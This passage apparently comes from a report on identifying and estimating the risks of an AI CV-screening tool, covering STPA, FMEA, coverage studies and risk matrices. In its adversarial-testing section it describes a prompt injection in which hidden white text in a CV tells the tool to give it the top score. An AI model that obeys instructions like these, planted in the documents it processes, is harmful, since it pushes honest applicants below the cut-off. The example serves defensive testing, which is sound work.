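Hazard catalogues collect risks that other people have described, and Irigoyen and colleagues review several of them. The AI Risk Repository sorts risks by cause and by subject, such as discrimination, privacy or misinformation. The AI Risk Atlas separates risks in a system's inputs, processing and outputs from non-technical risks. A team can use a catalogue to spot whole areas it has neglected. But an entry such as "discrimination" could apply to almost any AI system, so the company still has to work out how its own tool might discriminate, and against whom.

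Incident records show what has gone wrong in practice. At a British cancer centre, a team of seven listed 36 failure modes for lung radiotherapy. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) compared that list with two years of locally reported incidents. The hiring tool's company could compare its own list with its customers' support requests and with public databases of AI incidents. Both sources will contain few wrongful rejections, because rejected applicants seldom know that a mistake occurred.

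In adversarial testing, people deliberately try to make the system fail. Buscemi and colleagues include it among their checks for high-risk systems, along with stress tests on extreme cases and tests that introduce faults. For example, someone testing a CV-screening tool might hide a sentence in white text in a CV, telling the tool to give it the highest score. If this works, a cheating applicant could push honest applicants below the cut-off, and a team concerned only with wrongful rejections might not have thought of them.

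The people affected can describe consequences that developers haven't experienced. An organisation for people with chronic illnesses might point out that if the tool gives "long gap in employment" as the reason for a low score, recruiters may guess at the applicant's health. That could interfere with her privacy even if she gets the job.

*AI Risk Management* defines consultation as seeking views before making a decision, and allows advocacy groups and other representatives to stand in for the people affected. Its definition of a vulnerable group can include people whose livelihood depends on an AI system's decisions, even temporarily, such as after losing a job. Many of the hiring tool's applicants would therefore qualify, so the company should not treat vulnerability as rare.

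### What comparisons of the methods found

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the causal scenarios that the others had found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson invented the method. The handbook does not give the figures behind this claim, and independent evidence is more mixed.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided the students into three groups of seven, and each group analysed three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used a different method for each system (fault trees, FMEA or STPA), after two hours of training per method. The researchers counted the software safety requirements (rules the software must follow to prevent an accident) that the groups derived,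 and sorted them by type.

| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement reported | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time needed | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The groups using STPA produced the most requirements, both in total and per minute, but they took longer overall, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers combined the three lists without removing overlaps. The 44% is therefore STPA's share of everything the students wrote down, and it does not show how much of the real danger they found. The experiment was also small, with nine group results from students who had little experience of safety analysis.

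Sulaman and colleagues, by contrast, found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results in a single case, a car's forward collision avoidance system. They applied FMEA to the system and compared the findings with an earlier STPA. In a review for the nuclear industry, Teikari, of the Finnish research centre VTT, found that in some systems STPA had exposed faults that older methods had missed.

This evidence supports adding STPA to the older methods, but not replacing FMEA with it. None of the studies involved a system that judges people, so they are only indirect guidance for hiring, credit or policing. Recruiters' habits and missing feedback matter a great deal in such systems, so there is reason to expect STPA to be useful there, but nobody has yet shown this in a controlled comparison.

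### Using language models to generate hazards

Language models can produce a long list of hazards in minutes. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such lists contain anything new, using a program that plans radiotherapy automatically. Experts had already examined the program in two FMEAs, which listed 68 and 290 failure modes. Team members each worked with one of four language models and together obtained 190 candidate failure modes. They discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 that were not in the earlier analyses.

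The experts judged most of the 79 to be minor. The three they rated highest all concerned unclear responsibility: staff skip a check because they assume the software has done it, people leave the check to one another, or nobody has the task of checking. These resemble the recruiter who stops reading, and they show that an FMEA can find such scenarios if the analysts look beyond the software. The study had no comparison group of experts who spent the same extra time without a model, so some of the new findings may come just from looking at the same system a third time.

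AI models are weak at using context when they describe hazards. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from 3,000 car-industry hazard cases, all involving unintended acceleration, and tested nine models on it. Another model graded the answers, and its grades closely matched those of certified engineers. Given three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for describing how the hazard unfolds in the particular situation. In one case, the model left out that the road ran downhill and that the next car was 33 metres ahead. The published summary of that case doesn't mention a slope in the model's input, so the low scores may partly reflect missing information. The models were also poor at assigning risk classes.

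In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe an STPA program they built that creates an empty slot for each of the four ways that each control action could be unsafe. An AI model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip any of them. With models from five vendors, the program listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the model also drafts the control structure, and if it leaves a person out, the program creates no slots for that person. Tetteh and colleagues warn that tools of this kind may cite safety standards that do not exist and write requirements too vague to test.

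The order of work may matter as much as the choice of model. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who start from a model's list spend their time checking it, adopt its way of dividing up the problem and doubt their own ideas when the list lacks them. Siddique illustrates this with assumed numbers. Engineers working alone find 85% of the hazards and the model finds 65%. Engineers who review the model's draft keep only about a tenth of their ability to find anything new, partly because managers shorten the deadline. Together they find:

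0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 68%

If the engineers make their own list first and then ask the model for gaps, Siddique assumes that the model is partly tied to their way of thinking (a factor of 0.7) and that they accept 70% of its suggestions. The result is:

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 90%

Nobody has measured these inputs in safety work. The second calculation also leaves out the time pressure that the first includes. If engineers were again only 60% as effective as usual, the result would fall to about 67% and the advantage would disappear. Listing hazards before consulting a model is still sensible, but by Siddique's reasoning it helps only if managers leave enough time for it. The hiring tool's plan could reserve a fixed number of hours for work without a model.

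### Choosing and combining methods

The choice of method should depend on where harm is likely to arise. For the hiring tool, the company could begin by asking applicants' representatives what harms they fear, since both STPA and fault trees start from harms. It could then apply STPA to the decisions of managers and recruiters, and FMEA with guide words to the parser, the scoring model and the connections to other software. A fault tree is worth the effort for one or two of the most serious harms. Catalogues, incident records and language models are most useful after that, once the team has its own list to compare them with.

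A small company may not be able to do all this at once. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that developers of the most advanced AI models run a trial in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat and compare the results with the risks already recorded. Someone who already works in system safety can learn the method within a few weeks. The hiring tool's company could run such a trial on unread rejections alone.

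Any scenario can be split further, so the team needs a rule for stopping. A practical rule is to split a scenario only if the parts differ in who is harmed, how badly, how often, or what would prevent the harm. For example, the parser may fail on CVs with two columns and on CVs with tables. If the same applicants send both kinds and the same repair fixes both, one scenario is enough. If the parser also fails on CVs from screen-reader software, the company should list that separately, because it affects blind applicants and raises a question of disability discrimination. Splitting too finely is also dangerous, because a company could divide one serious risk into twenty small ones that each look acceptable.

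Some long lists of hazards are of little use. Companies often copy entries from a catalogue, such as "bias" or "lack of transparency", that would suit any product and that nobody can test. They also often record technical faults without the harms these could cause. Managers who read "parser accuracy below 95%" cannot tell whether the errors affect all applicants equally or mostly those who studied abroad. Other lists include harms such as "discrimination" without explaining how they could happen, so developers don't know what to fix. Companies may also list only problems they can already fix, especially if they write the list after finishing the design.

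Before accepting an entry, the team can give it to someone who has not worked on the tool. That person should be able to explain who gets hurt and through what sequence of events. This check does not measure how much even a careful list leaves out, or whether two teams would write the same one.

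## How complete a list of scenarios can be

Scenario coverage is the share of the ways a system can cause harm that an assessment lists. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require a complete list to compare with. Researchers instead estimate it by giving the same task to a second team, comparing a team's list with actual incidents, or asking experts to write a reference list. The main studies come from hospitals, chemical plants and building sites, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect from a team assessing hiring software.

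### Two groups, one hospital process

*Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) reports an experiment that tested whether two groups would write the same list of possible failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber recruited the groups from staff at two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each group separately applied FMEA to how hospitals prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if staff get the dose wrong. The same leader and facilitator guided both groups under the same ground rules, and each group had to agree on every entry.

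The two groups described the process in much the same way, and each listed 50 ways it could fail. Only 17 failures were on both lists. The published overlap of 17% is that number divided by the 100 entries on the two lists, but each group found 34% of the failures the other listed. Together they listed 83 different failures, so each group's list contained about 60% of the combined set.

The two groups also disagreed about which failures mattered most. No failure was in both groups' top five. The second group gave its highest score, 576, to a dose given at the wrong time. The first group listed the same failure but scored it 100. A manager who received only one report would have spent money on different problems depending on which group wrote it.

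Shebl suggests that the difference is partly due to who was in each group. The first group included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step, while the second had four pharmacists and added two pharmacy reviews. The experiment compared only two groups, so it cannot separate this effect from chance.

### What the hospital groups missed

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the same lists with three years of incident reports from the trust. They found 52 reports involving the two drugs and excluded those outside the scope of the groups' work, such as incidents with children or dialysis patients. The groups had listed the type of failure behind 13 of the remaining 22 reports (59%).

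Seven of the other nine incidents were missed doses, the most common problem in the reports. Neither group had listed this problem, though applying the guide word "missing" to the step of giving the drug would have identified it. In the remaining two incidents, someone had prescribed a drug by the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein.

The 59% figure is based on only 22 incidents, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 77%. Hospital staff also report few of their errors. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the harmful events found by reviewing patients' records. If staff report missed doses more readily than other mistakes, the groups' lists were better than they look. The lists could also be worse than they look, since the reports leave out failures that neither the groups nor the staff noticed.

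### A shared diagram with shared gaps

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients who take the blood-thinning drug warfarin. They formed two groups of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA. The other spent two hours on the structured what-if technique, in which a facilitator asks questions such as what would happen if the clinic did not obtain its list of patients.

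The FMEA group listed 72 risks and the what-if group listed 61. Two of the researchers compared the lists and found a full match for 16 of the FMEA group's risks, a partial match for 14 and no match for 42. The FMEA group had given 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of these 12 had a full match on the other list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match.

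The gaps the groups shared are more worrying. Both lists largely left out poor communication with other services, especially family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a main source of danger. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples. Both groups had worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only what the service controlled. The FMEA group raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but set this aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise.

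The hiring tool's company could make the same mistake if its diagram covered only the steps from receiving a CV to producing a score. Several scenarios in its table would then fall outside the diagram, such as the employer's software treating a missing score as zero. Potts and colleagues recommend writing down issues that seem out of scope and regularly reviewing whether the boundary should move.

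### Rates in factories and on building sites

Studies from other industries use different measures. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) used 69 descriptions of accidents and disturbances, most of them from seven Finnish process plants. They judged which contributing factors four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have revealed if a team had applied them to the whole plant. No team did so. The judges also knew what had gone wrong, and knowing this makes it easy to believe that a method would have found it.

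*Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* (2006) examines method statements, in which builders describe how they will do a job safely, from three British projects. It compares the hazards identified in them with those the writers should have found, given current knowledge. In the United States, Uddin, Albert and colleagues showed 287 workers photographs of building sites and asked them to name the hazards, for *Hazard Recognition Patterns Demonstrated by Construction Workers* (2020). A panel of 17 safety professionals had already listed the hazards in the photographs.

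| Study | Who or what looked for hazards | Yardstick | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Two hospital groups using FMEA | 22 reported incidents | 59% |
| Suokas and Pyy | Four methods, judged on paper | Contributing factors in 69 incidents | 55% |
| *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* | Method statements from three projects | Hazards identifiable from current knowledge | At most 66.5%, 72.8% and 89.9% |
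| Uddin and colleagues | 287 construction workers | Experts' list for 16 photographs | Over 60% for gravity, about 8% for chemicals, about 5% for radiation |

These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The best result came from a project in the nuclear industry, which suggests that coverage can be high where people have studied the hazards for decades. Even so, at most 6.7% of the method statements named every hazard they should have.

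The share of hazards that an analysis finds depends heavily on the kind of hazard. Suokas and Pyy put it at 66% for the physical parts of a plant, 49% for human actions and 33% for management and information. If the same holds for AI systems, the hiring tool's team will find most parser faults but overlook many of the ways managers and recruiters could misuse the scores.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) offers more encouraging evidence. Seven expert teams from different European countries analysed the same ammonia storage plant. They used many different methods and their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but all seven identified the most important hazardous events. They had an advantage over a team assessing hiring software, because everyone at an ammonia plant knows that the main danger is a release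 of ammonia. The organisers also gave all the teams the same documents, answers and assumptions.

Even a carefully applied method can produce an incomplete list. *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of offshore operators by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, notes that a HAZOP team can consider nearly every departure from the design and still miss what could cause one or what would follow from it. *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (Suokas, 1985) compared independent analyses of the same object and traced omissions partly to the search procedures. These procedures are more like rules of thumb than a fixed sequence of steps, so the results depend heavily on who applies them.

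### Estimating what two teams have missed

A company can estimate how many scenarios two teams have both missed by comparing their lists. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half of a second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

Suppose two independent teams assess the hiring tool. One lists 40 scenarios and the other 35, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it has also found half of all the scenarios that exist, its 35 must be half of the total, which is then 70:

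40 × 35 / 20 = 70

Together the teams have listed 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 different scenarios out of about 70. That is 79% coverage, with about 15 scenarios missing.

This method works only if the scenarios that the first team finds are no more likely than the others to be found by the second. Teams that think alike do not meet this condition. Suppose the tool can cause harm in 100 ways, and the two teams find 40 and 35 of them. If their findings are independent, they will have about 14 in common, and the formula will give the right answer, 40 × 35 / 14 = 100. But if both teams consist of software developers, they will tend to notice the same software faults and overlook the same habits of recruiters. They might then have 20 scenarios in common, which lowers the estimate to 70. Since the teams found 55 different scenarios between them, the company would believe that it had missed 15 when it had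 missed 45.

Such shared tendencies can be strong. If two of the construction workers had looked at the same photographs separately, both would probably have named the risk of a fall and missed the radiation. Potts and colleagues applied a version of the formula to their two groups and estimated that the warfarin service had 190 risks, of which the groups had listed about 110. The true number is probably higher, because both groups worked from a diagram that left out other services. For Shebl's hospital groups, the formula gives about 147 failures (50 × 50 / 17), which would mean that each group found only about a third of them.

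The result also depends on which entries count as the same scenario. In the warfarin study, the two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first, so they introduced partial matches and counted each as half. The simple formula would have given about 150 risks if they had counted partial matches as full ones, and about 265 if they had ignored them. The hiring tool's company should therefore set its matching rules before it compares the lists and have someone from neither team apply them.

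Most teams in one company think somewhat alike, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. The company can improve it by making the teams as different as possible, for instance by putting developers in one and former recruiters and applicants' representatives in the other. Both teams still have to search the whole system. If one looked only at software and the other only at recruiters, their lists would barely overlap, and the estimate would be far too high. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the scenarios are, so the 15 missing ones could be trivial or could include the worst harm the tool can do.

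### Estimating new kinds of failure from old ones

Once a system has run for a while, in tests or in real use, the company can use the failures it has observed to estimate the probability that the next failure will be of a kind not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures observed.

Suppose the company has recorded 2,000 failures of the hiring tool and sorted them by kind. Some kinds, such as CVs with two columns, occur hundreds of times, while 30 kinds occur only once. The estimate is then:

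30 / 2,000 = 1.5%

This is reasonable because 30 of the 2,000 failures in the record are each the only one of their kind, so 1.5% of the failures would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. If future failures resemble past ones, about 1.5% of them should also be new. With 4,000 failures in the following year, about 60 would be of kinds absent from the record.

Unlike the two-team calculation, this one does not estimate how many kinds of failure are missing, because those 60 failures could all be of one kind or of 60 different kinds. The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts failures into kinds. If staff treat every unusual layout as a separate kind, many kinds will occur only once and the estimate will rise.

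Two conditions are hard to meet in hiring. The first is that future failures resemble past ones, which they will not if the company changes the scoring model or if employers in a new industry start using the tool. The second is that the record is a fair sample of all failures. Complaints are not a fair sample, because few rejected applicants learn of a mistake. Experienced recruiters could produce a better record by reading a random sample of rejected applications and noting every mistake. Even then, 1.5% is only a share of failures, and a rare new failure could do much more harm than the familiar ones.

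### Known and unknown driving scenarios

ISO 21448, a standard for automated driving published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, such as when a camera cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers improve the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable | Engineers confirm that the car behaves as intended |
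| **Unknown** | Engineers search for these scenarios and gather evidence that the risk from the rest is low | No harm results, so these matter least |

Under the standard, a manufacturer should show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low, but need not find every one. The evidence can come from long test drives, simulations and randomly varied conditions. When a search reveals a new hazardous scenario, that scenario moves to the "known" row and the engineers can work on it. The hiring tool's parsing fault would likewise become known when someone first ran an oddly formatted CV through the parser.

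Manufacturers also need to know when they have collected enough driving data. Researchers have treated this as a version of the coupon collector's problem, a probability puzzle about how many packets someone has to buy to get every picture in a set. If traffic consisted of 100 equally common kinds of scenario, a recording of 100 scenarios would miss about 37 kinds, and seeing every kind would take about 519 scenarios on average. In real traffic, some kinds are far rarer than others. A kind that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios takes 10,000 scenarios on average to appear once, so the rarest kinds largely determine how long the recording must be.

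Other researchers look at variation within one kind of scenario, such as how hard the car ahead brakes, and add data until the pattern hardly changes. This is a useful stopping rule for situations that engineers already know, but they can't use it to tell whether they have missed another kind, such as an animal on the road. The coupon calculation has a similar weakness because engineers must know the number of kinds in advance. The Good–Turing estimate is more suitable for unknown kinds, but a car company would have to apply it to a sample that reflects the roads and weather in which customers will drive.

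### Whether open-ended use makes a complete list impossible

All these estimates assume a definite number of scenarios to find. Critics can object that an AI system with open-ended use has no such number. Twenty yes-or-no features of a job application and its circumstances, such as whether the CV has two columns and whether the employer is in a hurry, produce over a million combinations. People also keep inventing new uses, so a list that was complete in March could be incomplete by June. On this view, nobody can fulfil a legal duty to identify risks.

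The argument holds for individual sequences of events. The hospital groups could not list every way one process with two drugs might go wrong, and a general-purpose AI assistant can be used in far more ways. The hiring tool's range of uses falls between the two. Its provider has limited it to office jobs and one language, but applicants and employers will still do things the provider did not expect.

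Listing scenarios is useful even when the list is incomplete, because one control can often stop many scenarios, including some that nobody has listed. The ammonia tank in the study by Lauridsen and colleagues stands inside a concrete wall that can contain a leak whether the cause is rust, excess pressure or something the engineers never considered. Human review, which blocks every route in the hiring tool's fault tree, can also catch low scores with causes that the tree leaves out. To choose such controls, the company needs a complete list of harms and of the points where it could stop them, which is much shorter than a list of causes.

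*Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review of research on surgery, describes one study in which hospital staff identified 102 risks. They judged that their top 20 recommendations addressed about 75% of the total estimated risk. That total includes only the risks they had thought of, so the figure does not show how well the recommendations would work against risks they had missed.

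Broad controls don't cover every type of harm. Human review doesn't protect against a leak of applicants' health data, for example, so a team that has overlooked a whole type of harm may have no control against it. Broad controls can also fail. If recruiters stop reading rejections, every cause of a wrong score becomes dangerous at once, whether or not it is on the list. The company therefore has to examine possible failures of its broadest controls more closely than any single parser fault.

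A second reply to the critics is that the law does not require a complete list, since Article 9 covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks. This answers the complaint that the duty is impossible to meet, but it does not settle how much a provider must find. The hospital studies suggest that one workshop is weak evidence that a provider has found every foreseeable risk. If a second group of ordinary professionals would have listed a scenario within a few hours, it is hard to argue that the first group could not have foreseen it.

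A provider can make its list of scenarios more complete by repeating the search, and it may get better at searching. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) found that teams at Indonesian oil and gas facilities got better at identifying safeguards as they revalidated earlier studies, though this finding concerned protective measures and not the hazards themselves. Some scenarios will still come to light only after release, when applicants may already have lost jobs because of them.

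## Estimating how likely and how severe each harm is

After listing scenarios, the hiring tool's company needs to estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be so it can decide which scenarios to deal with first. It can count past events, ask experts for numbers in a structured way, or use a risk matrix to sort the scenarios into broad bands.

### Counting events and asking experts

Suppose employers always follow the tool's advice and reject 70,000 applications a year. Experienced recruiters read a random sample of 1,000 of these and judge that 20 came from people who deserved an interview. That is 2%, or about 1,400 wrong rejections a year. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.3% to 3.1%, or roughly 900 to 2,150 wrong rejections a year.

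For rarer harms, such as a leak of applicants' health data, the company may have no past incidents to count, so it can use structured expert judgment instead. Each expert separately writes down a best estimate, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the reasons for them. The experts then discuss where their answers differ and revise their numbers. Some versions also give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

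Experts often give error ranges that are too narrow. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an early exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which individual teams gave error ranges much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high, and every risk that falls in the cell gets that rating.

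This can reverse the true order of two risks. Suppose a matrix divides probability at 10%, and two harms fall in the same severity band. One is an 11% chance that an applicant loses 12 weeks' wages, and the other is a 9% chance that she loses 20. The expected losses are:

0.11 × 12 = 1.32 weeks

0.09 × 20 = 1.80 weeks

The 9% risk is more than a third larger, but the matrix ranks it lower because it falls just below the 10% line.

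Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. When the more probable harms are less severe, its ratings can be worse than random guesses.

Suppose, for example, that both scales run from 0 to 1 and are split into low and high at 0.5, and that the probability and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both scales, so it gets a low rating, and its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with probability 0.6 and severity 0.15 is high on one scale, so it gets a medium rating, but its risk is only 0.09. Under these assumptions, every hazard with a medium rating carries less risk than every hazard with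 a low one.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that severe harms are often rarer, because organisations have already worked to prevent them. They tested Cox's concern on twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. Every infection rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection rated low, although the risks rated low differed by a factor of 1,000. They produced a reversal only after adding four made-up data points that fitted the pattern of the real ones. This is modest reassurance, since the sample was small and the researchers assigned the severity scores themselves.

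Some matrices also contain plain mistakes. A review of 30 oil-industry papers in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes matrices in which some red cells stand for less risk than some yellow ones.

Defenders of risk matrices answer that critics study them without considering how people use them. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk management practitioner, writes that matrices can produce timely results in a well-led workshop, but accepts that they can mislead when users are inexperienced or biased. In a reply to Cox, he objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's article is poorly defined and that the article has no table describing the likelihood bands. The UK Ministry of Defence, in its guidance *Safety Risk Matrices*, values matrices for giving a quick view of the most significant issues. Vatanpour and colleagues also advise against abandoning matrices, as long as the ratings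 inform decisions and do not replace them.

Better definitions would help people choose the right band, but they cannot prevent reversed rankings, because some risks will always fall just on either side of a boundary. If the company has numerical estimates of likelihood and severity, it can multiply them to rank its risks without a matrix. A matrix is a reasonable way to sort a long list on the first day, when the company has only rough impressions. The company should not use it to judge the tool as a whole, because nobody can add ratings together to find out whether twenty low risks amount to a serious one or to very little.

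The company could also check its ratings by comparing each probability band with the number of wrong rejections that recruiters find in later samples. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a framework for weather warnings that similarly lets forecasters evaluate them consistently afterwards.

### How far expert teams disagree

The seven expert teams in the European ASSURANCE project identified the same main dangers at an ammonia plant, but their estimates differed widely. Six teams estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen, while the seventh counted how many things would have to go wrong at once. For a break in the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks, the estimates ranged from about once in 270 years to once in 6.7 million years.

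Some of the teams had assumed different pipe lengths and numbers of deliveries, so the organisers fixed these and asked for new estimates. The highest estimate was then between 6 and 100 times the lowest for seven of the eleven accidents, but still 14,000 times the lowest for the truck's unloading arm. One team had included causes such as the truck moving by accident, for which it had no failure data, and its result depended mostly on its guesses about these causes. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been 40 times the lowest. The team was not necessarily wrong, since trucks do sometimes move by accident.

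The teams also disagreed about severity. If a ship's tank broke in unfavourable weather, a concentration of ammonia high enough to kill 1% of people would reach 65 metres according to one team and 10 kilometres according to two others. They disagreed partly because they understood terms differently. For the refrigerated storage tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would still contain the liquid.

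The six teams agreed much more closely on the order of the risks. In the first round, all of them ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents. Estimates may therefore be more reliable for deciding what to work on first than for checking whether a risk is below a fixed limit. But rankings can differ too. The two hospital groups that assessed the same antibiotics shared none of their top five failures. The ammonia teams were specialists who could draw on databases of equipment failures, and nothing comparable exists for hiring software.

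In one respect, the hiring tool's risks are easier to estimate than an ammonia plant's, because the tool scores 100,000 applications a year and its common errors happen often enough for the company to count them.

### Per decision, per person or per year

The AI Act's definition of risk does not specify the event to which the probability of harm refers. Gasiola and colleagues show that this choice can make the same system look safe or dangerous. The 1,400 wrong rejections among the hiring tool's 100,000 applications could appear in the file in three ways:

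| Event | Probability | Band, if the matrix divides at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One application ends in a wrong rejection | 1.4% | Lower |
| Someone who sends ten applications through the tool gets at least one wrong rejection | About 13% | Higher |
| At least one applicant gets a wrong rejection during the year | Practically 100% | Higher |

The 13% assumes that the tool is equally likely to go wrong each time. But if it misreads an applicant's CV because of the layout, it will probably do so for all ten jobs, while applicants with ordinary CVs run much less risk.

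Averages can also hide discrimination. Suppose 10,000 of the applications come from people who studied abroad, and these account for half of the wrong rejections. The wrong rejection rate for this group is then 7%, compared with about 0.8% for everyone else. The company would miss this difference if it recorded only the overall rate of 1.4%.

### Why severity has no natural unit

Money is the usual way to put different harms on one scale. Gasiola and colleagues accept that this can work for the right to property or the freedom to conduct a business, but they think it does not fit rights such as freedom of expression. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission considered it impossible to quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

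Courts sometimes award money for such harms. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. But such an award compensates one person in one case, so it is a poor basis for concluding that 100 unlawful transfers are as bad as a €40,000 theft.

For the hiring tool, severity also depends on whom it rejects. An applicant who already has a job may hardly notice a wrong rejection, while someone who has been unemployed for a year may lose her home. If the tool marks an applicant down because of her ethnic origin, she suffers discrimination even if she would not have got the job anyway. Some consequences are hard to trace, such as when people stop applying after many rejections.

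One way to manage without a common unit of severity is to rank the harms. The company could agree that ethnic discrimination is worse than a late reply without deciding whether it is ten or a thousand times worse. It could not then multiply severity by probability, because ranks do not measure how much worse one harm is than another.

### Assessing severity first

Gasiola and colleagues compare several ways of combining probability and severity. The simplest is expected risk, which multiplies the two for each harm and adds up the results. Its weakness is that an extreme harm can add almost nothing to the total if it is improbable enough.

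They argue that the AI Act instead implies a severity-first approach, in which the assessor judges severity before considering probability. If resources are short, the assessor can limit the work on probability to harms above a severity threshold. They combine this approach with weighing the harm against the system's purpose and the costs of regulation. They base their argument on how the Act classifies systems. For example, it bans the police, with some exceptions, from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, without requiring anyone to show that harm is probable. For the uses on its high-risk list, a low probability of harm matters only later, as a possible ground for exemption.

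Mahler (2022) explains this structure differently in *Between risk management and proportionality*, an analysis of the Commission's original proposal, arguing that the risk levels serve mainly to keep a law with a very broad definition of AI from regulating too much. If so, a provider can learn little from the classification about how to estimate the risks of its own system. The severity-first approach may still be sensible, but the Act offers only weak support for treating it as a requirement under Article 9.

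For the hiring tool, the approach would require the team to estimate the probability of ethnic discrimination even if everyone expected it to be rare. The team could set aside a rejection letter that arrives two days late. But small harms can add up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health only slightly. The company can account for this by judging severity both for one applicant and for everyone affected together.

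A provider that wants a low score can report the probability per decision, use the lower end of every range, or collect very little data. Suppose the company runs 30 oddly formatted CVs through the parser and sees no failures. It could report a probability of zero, although a true failure rate of almost 10% would still give this result about one time in twenty. With 300 CVs and no failures, the same reasoning would rule out rates above about 1%. A company that reports zero whenever it sees no failures therefore has a reason to test less. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which makes a convenient choice easier to spot.

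### The view that rights cannot be scored

Some lawyers reject scoring altogether. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, describe a traditional approach in which someone either respects a right or violates it, so a score of 2 out of 5 for discrimination makes no sense. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* similarly argues that nobody can certify compliance with fundamental rights through technical standards, because violations depend too much on context and a judge has to decide them.

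Other researchers do produce scores. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* presents FRIAct, a method that combines severity and probability into a number for each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes estimating the size of a risk first and then applying a legal balancing test. Malgieri and Santos take a middle position, placing interferences with rights on a spectrum from ordinary social contact to outright violation. They propose measuring severity on several parameters, including how the people affected perceive it.

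The critics have a point, because a low score could make an unlawful practice look tolerable. But the hiring tool's company has to act before any judge has ruled. Even without scores, it must choose whether to fix the parser or the treatment of foreign diplomas first. It can count the people affected and describe how badly each harm would affect them, then use a separate legal analysis to decide whether an interference is acceptable.

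Many providers have not yet chosen between these views. The EU's fundamental rights agency interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and reported that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess such risks systematically (FRA, 2025).

### Recording uncertainty

A reviewer who sees only "probability: low" cannot tell whether the company counted thousands of cases or guessed. The risk management file should therefore show how the team reached each estimate and how wrong it could be. An entry for the hiring tool might look like this:

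| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An employer rejects a qualified applicant because the tool scored her too low |
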